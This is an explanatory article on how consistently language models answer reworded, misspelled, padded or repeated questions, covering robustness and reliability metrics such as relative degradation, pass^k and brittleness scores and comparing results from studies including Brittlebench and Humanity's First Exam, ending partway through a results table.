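# Robustness of Language Models Across Conditions: Why No Current Model Is Consistently Reliable and What That Means for Deployment

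## What does robustness mean, and when is one model more robust than all others?

A language model's robustness is the degree to which its behaviour stays correct or unchanged when something incidental changes in its input text or in the software around it. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text in reply. Companies use these models to answer customers, write code and, as agents, carry out multi-step tasks with tools. Developers mostly compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A benchmark normally words each question only one way, while users word the same question in different ways.

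Users can ask the same question in different ways. One asks, "A train leaves at 14:40 and the journey takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive?" A second, in a hurry, types, "A trian leaves at 14:40 and the jorney takes 95 minuets. When dose it arive?" A third writes, "If a 95-minute rail journey starts at 14:40, at what time does it end?" A fourth pastes in a paragraph about the station café before asking the first user's question. The answer is 16:15 every time, because every version gives the same departure time and journey length. Two customers who ask the same thing in different words should get the same answer. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, add that conflicting answers cast doubt on whether a model has captured the meaning of a question or relies on surface cues.

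Models do break this expectation, sometimes after only a small change to the prompt. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, asked Llama2-chat, a small model from Meta, whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous. It wrongly answered yes, but answered no when the same question was written in capital letters. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, gave Microsoft's Phi-4 an arithmetic problem about the thickness of four books. Phi-4 solved it in the original wording, in a very polite version and in a version addressed to an artist. When the problem was split into a series of smaller questions, it replied that it had too little information.

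### Kinds of perturbation

A perturbation is a change that a tester makes to a model's input or working environment to see whether the model's behaviour changes. It is meaning-preserving if the correct answer, and the information needed to find it, stay the same. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applies that standard to its typos, paraphrases and other edits. A language model checked samples of every kind of edit, three experts labelled samples of the riskiest kinds, and 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information.

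Some perturbations change how the question is written, through typos, odd spacing, capitals, synonyms, or a new sentence structure. Others keep the question the same and change the text around it, by adding an irrelevant passage, putting stray punctuation at either end, or reordering the options in a multiple-choice test.

More can go wrong with an agent, since it also depends on documents and tools. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) perturbs the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier steps and the tool descriptions. It changes each of these four in three ways, by removing information, adding something irrelevant or inserting something false, which makes twelve families of perturbation. Removing information on its own breaks the rule about preserving meaning, because an agent cannot value a corporate acquisition without the figure the valuation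 depends on. *AgentPerturb* keeps such tasks solvable by letting the agent ask a simulated user for what is missing.

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so repeating a run with nothing changed can produce a different answer. Any careful test therefore includes repeated runs, because without them a tester cannot tell the effect of rewording a prompt from ordinary variation.

The perturbations discussed here represent variation that arises in ordinary use, from users, documents and software. They differ from deliberate attacks, in which someone searches for an input that will make a model fail.

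### Two claims that people run together

A condition is one combination of task, perturbation and model setting. A model dominates if, on a stated measure, it does at least as well as every other model in every condition tested. The dominance claim is that no model dominates, and the reliability claim is that no model is good enough in every condition.

Whether a model dominates its rivals is a separate question from whether it is reliable enough to use. If two models both answer at least 999 questions in 1,000 correctly in every condition, and each is slightly ahead in some of them, neither dominates, but either would do for most purposes. If one model scores 60 in every condition and its rivals score 50, it dominates but is still too unreliable to be trusted with a task like sending out invoices.

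The claims also need different evidence. A test of dominance must compare all the strong models, often across gaps of only a point or two. Reliability is judged against a threshold that depends on the use. One wrong answer in fifty may be tolerable in a search aid but not in a pharmacy. Once a deployer has set the threshold, a model that clearly falls below it in even one condition is not reliable enough, however its competitors perform.

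NIST, the US standards institute, makes the same distinction in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), using definitions from international standards. It defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", without setting a minimum for that level. It defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure", for a given time and under given conditions. For a language model, that means being right every time it matters, across repeated runs as well as perturbations. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats robustness as one of four dimensions of reliability and stresses that a highly capable system can be unreliable, while a weaker one can be highly reliable within its limits.

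### The basic measures

Let C be the clean score, a model's score on the unperturbed version of a test, and P the perturbed score, its score on the perturbed version of the same test. Then:

absolute drop = C − P

relative degradation = 100(C − P)/C

The absolute drop is the number of percentage points a model loses, and relative degradation is the share of its clean score that it loses. Xu and colleagues divide by the clean score, C, because a model with a low clean score has few points to lose and could look robust for that reason alone. Ackerman and colleagues point out that relative degradation treats losses and gains unequally when computed question by question: a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 is a loss of 87.5%, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 is a gain of 700%. If the original score is zero, the measure is undefined. They propose Cohen's h, a standard statistic that takes 2·arcsin(√score) for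 each of the two scores and subtracts, so that a rise and a fall between the same two scores have equal size.

Drops compare totals. Output consistency depends on the individual answers:

output consistency = (questions answered identically in all conditions)/(all questions)

This standard is strict. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, put each question to a model under 24 conditions and count the question as inconsistent if even one answer deviates. The standard ignores correctness, so a model could reach perfect consistency by always choosing option A. A flip is a change in the answer to a single question, either between right and wrong or from one answer to another, when the condition changes. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, notes that a question which keeps one wrong answer never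 flips.

Repeated runs need measures of their own. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, and pass^k is the probability that all k are. If a tester runs a question n times and c of the runs are correct, the estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k)/(n choose k)

pass^k = (c choose k)/(n choose k)

Here "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. Pass@k suits programming, where automatic tests can identify an attempt that works. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of agents in settings such as customer service, introduced pass^k for work in which every attempt counts. The two scores can differ widely. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) runs each question six times and extends the count to groups of closely related questions. If five of the six runs are correct, the single-try score is 83%. Pass@4 is 100%, since any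 four runs include a correct one, but pass^4 is 33%, since 5 of the 15 ways to pick four runs avoid the wrong one.

The formulas hold only if the runs are interchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that, for agents, this means the changes one run makes to the outside world must not affect later runs. If an agent deletes a file in its first run, the tester has to restore it before the second.

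An average score doesn't determine pass^k either. Suppose two models each average 90% on 100 questions. The first is right every time on 90 questions and wrong every time on the other ten, so its pass^4 is 90%. The second is right nine times in ten on every question, so its pass^4 is 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 66%. The first model is much easier to use because its owner can find out which questions to avoid giving it.

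### When the measure decides the winner

Suppose two models, A and B, take the same test clean and under three perturbations. The numbers are invented.

| | Clean | Misspelled | Reworded | Irrelevant text | Mean perturbed score | Mean absolute drop | Mean relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 80 | 85 | 88 | 84.3 | 5.7 | 6.3% |
| Model B | 70 | 69 | 68 | 69 | 68.7 | 1.3 | 1.9% |

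Model A has the higher perturbed score in all three conditions, so it dominates on that measure. Model B loses less in all three, so it dominates on absolute drop and relative degradation. Which model is more robust therefore depends on the measure. A buyer should usually care more about the perturbed score, because it reflects the quality of the answers users receive. The loss shows how well the clean score predicts performance under perturbation. If the job requires a score of 95, neither model is good enough, regardless of which measure the buyer prefers.

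On APEX-Agents, a set of professional tasks from banking, consulting and law, Xu and colleagues found that Kimi-K3's score fell from 40.0 to 39.0 when the tasks were perturbed, while GPT-5.6-Sol's fell from 85.5 to 80.6. Kimi-K3's relative degradation of 2.5% was the smallest among ten models, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.6-Sol, but its perturbed score was less than half as high. The clean scores come from only 25 tasks, so a one-point loss is too small to distinguish from chance.

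### Averages, rankings and single answers

A model's average score can stay the same while its individual answers change. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. A tester then rewords every question, and five right answers become wrong while five wrong answers become right. The score is still 90, so the absolute drop is zero, but ten answers have flipped and the model was right both times on only 85 questions. Thakur and colleagues express this instability as a range around the reported score. Worst-case accuracy is the reported score minus the share of questions that at least one rewording changes from right to wrong, which gives 85 in this example. Best-case accuracy is the reported score plus the share that at least one rewording changes from wrong to right, which gives 95.

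Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, found nearly this pattern in GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. It answered 39 of 50 questions correctly both before and after they changed the labels on the answer options. Five right answers became wrong, five wrong answers became right, and one wrong answer changed to a different wrong answer. They picked this case afterwards as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how common such exact cancellation is. Four answers also changed when they repeated the questions without relabelling, so we cannot attribute all eleven changes to the new labels.

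Larger experiments confirm that average accuracy can stay steady while the answers to individual questions change. Faghih and colleagues reworded questions for 13 models and found that average accuracy typically moved by 0 to 5%, while up to 23% of questions changed between right and wrong. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed long runs of nonsense words in front of questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.5's accuracy moved by at most 0.9 points on any of them. Gains and losses can cancel out in that figure, so they also ran each question repeatedly and measured how much its success rate changed in either direction. The average size of these changes, after subtracting an estimate of random noise, reached 4.9 points on one benchmark. They also warn against treating small changes as robustness when a model scores very low to begin with. GPT-4.1's accuracy barely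 changed on one very hard test, but it had answered only 3.8% of the questions correctly.

If every model loses five points, the average falls but the ranking stays the same. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports roughly this result for paraphrased benchmarks, where scores fell and rankings largely held. Romanou and colleagues, by contrast, found that a single perturbation altered the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases. The two findings are compatible because a ranking can change and still be very close to the original. Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same models agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. If two neighbours in a list of ten swap places, the ranking has changed, but the most common form of rank correlation is still about 0.99. Dominance depends only on the top of the list, so a count of altered rankings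 does not by itself show that the leader ever lost its place.

### Early attempts to measure robustness

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built one of the first systematic tests, *PromptRobust*. They altered the instruction that comes before a question at four levels: characters, words, added sentences, and phrasing that imitates speakers of other languages. This gave them 4,788 altered instructions across 13 datasets. Their "performance drop rate" is relative degradation expressed as a fraction. Word-level changes caused the largest drop, averaging 33% in the paper's results (its introduction gives 39%). Zhu and colleagues meant to imitate users' slips, but they used attack algorithms to find the harmful wordings, so the losses they report are closer to a bad case than to typical use. GPT-4 lost only 8%, but because of the cost they did not run the search against it and instead reused wordings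 tuned to defeat ChatGPT.

In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) of NVIDIA tested open models with ten ordinary instructions rather than searching for harmful wordings. They also reordered the answer options and repeated runs with five random seeds. Their consistency rate is the share of pairs of answers that agree, which is less strict than output consistency. If nine out of ten answers match, 36 of the 45 pairs agree, so the question scores 80% on consistency rate but zero on output consistency. Across random seeds on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, Llama-3.1 405B had a consistency rate of 83.3%, but it gave the same answer under all five seeds on only 73.4% of questions. On AGIEval, a set of exam questions, the smallest model tested, Qwen2 7B, was the most consistent across seeds, at 95.8%, despite its low accuracy.

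Their results also show how much a comparison can depend on the order of the answer options, which nobody reports. On MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1 405B led Llama-3.1 70B by one point with the options in one order (70.5% to 69.5%) and by twelve points in another (75% to 63%).

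## Does any model stay ahead when questions are reworded or noisy?

In the largest comparisons of reworded and noisy questions, no model leads in every condition. However, most of the leads among the top models are too small to trust, and the strongest models now on sale were not tested. The comparisons therefore do not rule out a model that stays ahead in every condition.

### What Brittlebench tested

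*Brittlebench* is the broadest comparison. The figures here come from its revision of 23 October 2026 and differ from those in the March version. Romanou and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and six open-weight models, which anyone can download. The six are three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and three of Meta's Llama models. The "32B" in a name such as Qwen3 32B means the model has 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They gave each model six multiple-choice tests, which cover 57 subjects from school to professional level (MMLU), school science (ARC), popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA), mathematical word problems (MathQA), graduate-level science (GPQA) and logic (LogiQA).

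The fifteen perturbations form four groups. Word-level noise includes typos, deleted function words such as "of", stray spaces, and words split in two or run together. Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at both ends of the prompt. Added context consists of a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase. Paraphrasing changes the question's words or structure, or rewrites it freely. The typo setting selects each word with a probability of one half, so it represents very careless typing.

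Noise this heavy could make a question unanswerable, but GPT-5 found only five such cases among 2,400 samples of the four riskiest edits. Human experts agreed with its verdicts 94% of the time. Typical failures were a space that broke up "greater than" and a deleted "of" that left a quantity ambiguous. In *perturber*, a paper on a software tool that makes similar edits, Tran (2026) had another model judge the broader question of whether the text kept its meaning. The model judged that every padded text did, but only 74% of the texts with word-level changes. Tran used different edits and far fewer examples, but the result suggests that part of the loss from word-level noise may come from damage to the question itself.

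### Separating hard questions from unstable answers

A model can get an answer wrong because the question is hard for it or because of the particular version of the prompt. Romanou and colleagues separate the two causes by splitting the variance of a model's results, a measure of how much the results differ from one another. In this invented example, 1 stands for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

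| | Clean | Typos | Quotation marks | Paraphrase | Share right | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Question 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Question 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model is right in 8 of 16 cases. For a list of ones and zeros, the variance is the share of ones times the share of zeros, so the total here is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. To find how much of it comes from difficulty, take each question's share of right answers (1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0) and average the squared distances from the overall share of 0.5. That gives (0.25 + 0 + 0 + 0.25)/4 = 0.125. Sensitivity to the prompt accounts for the rest, which equals the average of the last column: (0 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0)/4 = 0.125. In general:

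total variance = variance of the questions' averages + average variance within a question

The brittleness score is the within-question share of total variance, here 50%. It was roughly half for most of the open-weight models in *Brittlebench*. The two commercial models had less variance overall, but prompt sensitivity still made up more than a quarter of it. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so the within-question part also includes ordinary variation between runs, and they treat it as an upper limit on the effect of the perturbations.

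The brittleness score is a poor guide to which model to choose, because it measures the share of a model's variance that lies within questions, not the amount. Suppose another model takes the same four questions and gets 15 of the 16 cases right, failing only question 3 with typos. Its total variance is only about 0.059, but 0.047 of that lies within question 3. Its brittleness score is therefore 80%, worse than the 50% of a model that was wrong half the time.

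### A different leader in each group

The losses in points are easier to compare. The table gives each model's clean score, averaged over the six tests, and the points it lost in each group.

| Model | Clean score | Word-level noise | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
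| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Claude Opus 4.5 lost the least to word-level noise, GPT-5 to padding, Qwen3 4B to added context and Llama 3.1 70B to paraphrase. Llama 3.1 70B's −0.01 means no loss, since all three kinds of paraphrase raised its average, by 1.9 to 2.4 points. They also raised Llama 3.1 8B's average. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may cope well with paraphrases. Alternatively, GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may have made the questions easier by using more standard language.

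Each loss in the table comes from the worst perturbation in its group, so it is larger than a typical edit would cause. Using the worst case also affects which model loses least. Claude's loss of 6.49 points comes from runs of extra spaces, while typos lower its score by only 4.28. If we instead average the losses across the six kinds of word-level noise, Qwen3 32B loses least, at 2.5 points, followed by Qwen3 8B at 2.7 and Claude at 3.2.

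The leads are also small compared with the uncertainty. Romanou and colleagues estimated how much each loss depends on the choice of tests by redrawing the six tests at random, with repeats, 10,000 times. For word-level noise, the 95% interval runs from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and from 4.2 to 15.5 for the runner-up, Llama 3.1 70B. For padding, GPT-5's interval runs from 0 to 10.9. The winner's interval overlaps the runner-up's in every group. Overlap doesn't prove that two models are equally robust, but Qwen3 4B's lead in added context is 0.04 points, which is too small to justify choosing a model. Some of the larger gaps do stand out. For padding, Llama 3.1 8B's entire interval is at or above 15 points, while Claude's ends below 5. Quotation marks alone cut Llama 3.1 8B's score in half.

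### Scores under perturbation

Qwen3 32B had the highest perturbed score under 12 of the 15 perturbations, and Claude had the highest under the other three: typos, padding with line breaks and padding with spaces. Claude led Qwen3 32B by less than half a point for typos and line breaks, but by about four points for spaces.

Qwen3 32B's lead depends on whether the prompt includes worked examples. The results so far come from prompts that contain only the question. When Romanou and colleagues added a few worked examples before the question, Qwen3 32B still had the highest score of the six open-weight models on clean questions, but typos lowered its score by 18.3 points. It fell to fourth place, more than eight points behind Qwen3 8B.

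The leading model can also change on tasks that require a written solution. On GSM8K, which contains school math problems, Qwen3 32B beat Llama 3.3 70B by 65 to 54 on clean questions. Padding cut Qwen's score to 20 and Llama's only to 49. With added context, Qwen fell to 54 while Llama rose to 66. On HumanEval, a programming test, word-level noise brought both models below 2%, largely because they copied the broken words from the prompt into their code, and even a program with correct logic won't run with a space in the middle of a variable name.

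Qwen3 32B's lead over Claude is doubtful because the scoring software read the chosen option from a marked answer field, so a model could lose points by answering in the wrong format. In a separate analysis of chain-of-thought prompting, Romanou and colleagues left out questions for which they could not extract an answer, and Claude's clean score was 92%, compared with 78.6% in the main results. The two analyses may weight the six tests differently, but a gap that wide suggests that many of Claude's errors in the main results were formatting failures. A similar correction could raise the other models' scores too, so the true order is unclear.

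GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it did very little thinking before answering. It scored lower on the unaltered questions than Qwen3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, so its score is a poor guide to GPT-5 at full strength. Romanou and colleagues call the results a lower bound on its performance. That is plausible for its scores, but more reasoning might not have reduced the drop when questions were altered. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a later model, GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched off and with reasoning set to high. They put typos in 10% of the words, either by replacing one letter with a neighbouring key or by swapping two adjacent letters. Replacing letters lowered the model's score by 9.3 points without reasoning and 14.7 with it. They used only 100 questions from each of four tests, so the difference is uncertain,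 but the results don't suggest that reasoning protects a model from typos. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced both of the commercial models in *Brittlebench*, and its results may not apply to their successors.

### How much typos matter depends on the test

In the experiment by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, the winner also depended on whether models were ranked by how little their scores fell or by the scores themselves. GPT-4o's scores fell least with wrong-key typos, while those of GPT-5.4 without reasoning fell least with swapped letters. GPT-5.4 without reasoning had the highest average score with both kinds of typo, but it did not lead on every test. With wrong-key typos, GPT-4o beat it 82 to 77 on yes-or-no questions about a passage, though with 100 questions, a five-point gap could easily be chance.

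Typos also hurt some smaller models much more than others. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares 41 open models on sorting users' requests by what the user wants. Among those that did reasonably well on clean text, typos lowered the score of Qwen2.5 7B by only 1.3 points, Llama 3.1 8B by 6.9 and a small DeepSeek model by 25.9. Writing everything in lower case did no measurable harm, and removing punctuation did almost none. The researchers tested only one random set of typos, and they warn that Qwen2.5's loss may not be as small with another set.

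Models may differ little when the noise is lighter. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on French text, and they lost between 0.63 and 1.79 points on average at the higher of two noise levels. Keyboard typos lowered scores the most, but by no more than about four points for any model. A company whose customers write fairly clean text would learn little from a ranking based on half-misspelled questions.

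Real messages can have several flaws at once, so testing one perturbation at a time can understate how much accuracy a model loses. Romanou and colleagues gave Qwen3 8B MMLU questions altered by pairs of perturbations. Some pairs cut its accuracy by up to about 45%, much more than either change did alone, and the order of the changes affected the result. Because they tested only one model on one benchmark, the experiment can't show whether another model would have stayed ahead.

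### Does the order of models change?

Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open-weight models separately on each test, and perturbations changed the ranking in 63% of cases. Chance alone would reorder some models that score close together. The size of the change depended on the perturbation. Among six models, swapping two neighbours gives a rank correlation of 0.94, and dropping one model by three places gives 0.66. When prompts included no worked examples, the average correlation was lowest for padding with line breaks (0.63) and quotation marks (0.67). It was 0.82 for typos, between 0.84 and 0.89 for paraphrases, and highest for extra spaces around punctuation (0.91).

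The ranking is much steadier when we average each model's scores over all six tests. Nine of the fifteen perturbations then leave it unchanged, and the other six each swap one pair of adjacent models. Four of those swaps are between Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, whose clean scores are less than two points apart. Qwen3 32B loses first place among the open-weight models only once, to Qwen3 8B, when the prompt has spaces at both ends. A figure such as 63% therefore reflects rankings on individual tests more than which model is best overall.

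### Synonyms and sentence structure

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested more models with fewer kinds of change. They had a language model replace words with synonyms in one version of each question. In another version, they kept the words but changed the sentence structure, for instance from active to passive. They gave both versions to 23 models, with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters, on three tests. They used 15,858 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 questions from SQuAD, in which a model must find the answer in a Wikipedia passage. The third test, AMEGA, has 135 open questions about clinical cases, and a language model marks the answers against medical guidelines.

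Replacing words with synonyms lowered scores more than changing sentence structure did. On MMLU, the average drop was 7.7 points for synonyms and 1.6 for structure. The drops were 3.4 and 2.7 points on SQuAD, and 1.3 and 0.5 points out of 50 on AMEGA. Part of the MMLU drop may be due to poor synonyms. In one example from Kostić and colleagues, the correct answer "Hierarchy of needs", the name of psychologist Abraham Maslow's theory, becomes "Ladder of necessities", which might make even a student who knew the theory hesitate.

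Kendall's τ, a form of rank correlation, measures how well the models' rankings held up. It is the number of model pairs that stayed in the same order minus the number that changed order, divided by the total number of pairs. On MMLU, τ was 0.98 when synonyms were substituted and 0.99 when sentence structure changed, so only about one to three of the 253 pairs changed order. Rankings were less stable on SQuAD (0.93 and 0.87) and AMEGA (0.89 and 0.87), where a τ of 0.87 means that about 16 pairs changed order. On SQuAD, for example, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, rose from 14th to 9th when sentence structure changed.

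Most of this movement was below first place. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest score on MMLU and AMEGA in all three versions, although its lead on MMLU was at most 0.6 points. On SQuAD, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed first when answers were scored by word overlap with the correct one. When only exact matches counted, it was slightly behind Mistral Large on the original questions and ahead by five questions in 1,000 on the version with synonyms. GPT-OSS-120B doesn't lead on every benchmark mainly because it is mediocre at SQuAD, even on the original questions.

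### Why studies disagree about rankings

The results in Lunardi and colleagues' *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* are more reassuring about rankings. They tested 34 models on questions from six multiple-choice tests, using GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 questions. Most models did worse on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 scored lower than on the original wording, five stayed about the same and one improved. But the models' order changed little, with a rank correlation (τ) above 0.9 between the original and paraphrased rankings on all six tests.

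One reason is that their models started far apart, with average accuracy ranging from 24% to 87%. A model that loses a few points rarely falls below one that scored ten points lower. When models are close together, small changes are enough to reorder them, as with the two 70B Llama models in *Brittlebench*.

The studies also count changes differently. 34 models form 561 pairs, so 28 pairs can change order before τ falls to 0.9. The six open-weight models in *Brittlebench* form only 15 pairs, so a single swap lowers τ to 0.87, and Romanou and colleagues would count the ranking as changed. The same amount of instability can therefore be described as "largely stable" in a long list and "changed" in a short one.

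Lunardi and colleagues also averaged out much of the variation. They ranked the models by their median score across 1,000 random mixtures of wordings, each using the original or one of its paraphrases for every question, so a wording that hurt one model on one question had little effect on the result. Romanou and colleagues kept each perturbation separate and included padding, which disturbed rankings far more than paraphrase did. Scoring may also matter, because Lunardi and colleagues took each model's most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) as its answer, which gave models less opportunity to lose points by rambling or leaving out the answer field.

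Finally, models tend to struggle with the same rewordings, so their scores fall together. For each of eight open models, Thakur and colleagues ranked 32 kinds of rewording by how many correct answers became wrong. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.77. Splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions made 48.9% of correct answers wrong, while changing the whitespace did so for 11.7%.

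In that experiment, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had the highest reported score on all three tests. Worst-case accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model gets every rewording right. GPT-OSS-20B also led on this measure in two tests and trailed Phi-4 by one question out of 500 in the third, but its worst-case accuracy was only 38% on school mathematics, 23% on MMLU and 16% on harder mathematics.

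## How often is the best model right every time?

GPT-OSS-20B, whose answers held up under so few of the 32 kinds of rewording, is a small open-weight model. The strongest commercial models do much better on *Humanity's First Exam*, Google's test of easy questions, but none is right every time. The top scorer, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try, but it succeeded only 92.4% of the time when it had to answer four closely related questions correctly four times each.

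### How the exam works

Kelly and colleagues started from the elementary mistakes that people post on social media after a new model comes out. They listed 23 basic skills, such as counting objects, reversing a string of letters or reading text in a picture, and wrote new questions that each need only one skill. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many in front have no rising steam. Each question had to be easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and absurd for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models then on the market also had to fail it at least once in four tries.

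They then wrote four variants of each question by changing names, the order of clauses or the picture, while keeping the skill and difficulty the same. Again, at least one model had to answer each variant incorrectly, this time out of a panel of seven. This produced 315 families of five questions.

Four people answered the original question in each family using only pen and paper or a blank scratchpad, and they were right 80.3% of the time. Kelly and colleagues dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four people had solved the original question. They dropped another 115 after an audit for ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers and unfaithful variants, then removed one variant from each remaining family. That left an exam of 136 families of four, or 544 questions. People were right on 90.8% of their attempts at the remaining original questions and typically needed about a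 minute.

Eighteen models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic answered every question six times, without a calculator, web search or other tools. The main measure, family pass^4, is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly in four runs each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. It equals the product of the four questions' pass^4 scores.

A question answered correctly in five of six runs has a pass^4 of only 33%, so one wrong answer among the family's 24 answers lowers its score from 100% to 33%. A second wrong answer, on a different question, lowers it to 11%.

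### Small differences become large ones

The table shows the five best models and three others, each at the highest reasoning effort tested. The last column includes the 95% margin of error.

| Model | One question, one try | One question, four tries (pass^4) | Four questions, four tries each (family pass^4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% ± 4.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% ± 5.2 |
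| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% ± 5.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% ± 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% ± 6.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% ± 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% ± 7.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% ± 6.0 |

The top five models score 96% to 98% on a single try but average 85.8% on family pass^4. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try, but by 29.4 points when all 16 answers must be right.

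The gap widens because small error rates compound. Suppose a model has a 97.8% chance of answering each question correctly, and its errors are independent. Its chance of getting 16 answers right in a row is 0.978 to the 16th power, or about 70%. With a 99% chance per answer, it would be about 85%. To get all 16 right 99% of the time, the model would need about a 99.94% chance per answer.

GPT-6.2 Astra's score is 92.4%, well above 70%, because its errors are concentrated on particular questions. If its errors were independent, it would get the same question right four times in a row 91.5% of the time (0.978 to the fourth power), but it does so 97.5% of the time. If failures on the four questions in a family were also independent, the family score would be 0.975 to the fourth power, or 90.4%. The actual score is two points higher because failures fall in the same families slightly more often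 than they would by chance.

Errors cluster on the same tasks even more strongly when the work is harder. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of financial auditing, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of individual attempts and passed all eight attempts on 44% of tasks. If its errors had been independent, the second figure would have been 5%. Clustering also varies by model. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3 passed 28% and 29% of individual attempts, but Gemini passed all eight on 18% of tasks and Kimi on none.

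*Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking work, notes that a measured pass^k predicts future attempts only if the setup stays fixed. An update to the model or its settings can therefore make the figure outdated.

### Errors that repeat and errors that come and go

Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the rest comes from questions it got right in some runs and wrong in others.

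Nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors recur when it is asked the same question again. Its chance of getting a question right in all four tries is 97.5%, barely lower than its 97.9% chance of getting it right at least once. The remaining 2.1% is about 11 of the 544 questions, which it almost never answers correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 has an 87.8% chance of being right all four times and a 94.2% chance of being right at least once, and for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite the chances are 52.6% and 83.6%, so these models change their answers much more often.

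A user can expose an unstable answer by asking again and comparing the answers, but this won't reveal an error that the model makes every time. A tester who knows the correct answer can find that kind of error in a single run, but may miss an occasional error in a short test.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because the 12 best models have at least a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once in a family. That standard is lenient, since a model that fails three of the four questions every time can still meet it with one correct answer out of 16.

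The way failures are spread within families is better evidence for their conclusion. If a model couldn't count overlapping objects, for example, it should fail most of the questions in a family that tests this. Kelly and colleagues measured this clustering with an intraclass correlation, which is 0 if failing one question doesn't help predict failures on the others in the family and 1 if a model always passes or fails whole families. For the 12 best models it was only 0.09 to 0.20. In 61% to 85% of the families where one of these models made a mistake, it made mistakes on only one question and answered the other three correctly in every run.

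A correct answer to one question is weak evidence that the model will answer a closely related question correctly. But different models tend to fail the same questions, so the failures aren't random.

### Does GPT-6.2 Astra dominate?

Kelly and colleagues group the families into four categories. The table gives family pass^4 for the top four models and two others.

| Model | Math and rule-following (40 families) | Reasoning and language (18) | Spatial and positional (27) | Vision (51) |
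|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 96.0% | 83.7% | 85.6% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 97.5% | 83.3% | 86.4% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 88.9% | 84.0% | 73.9% |
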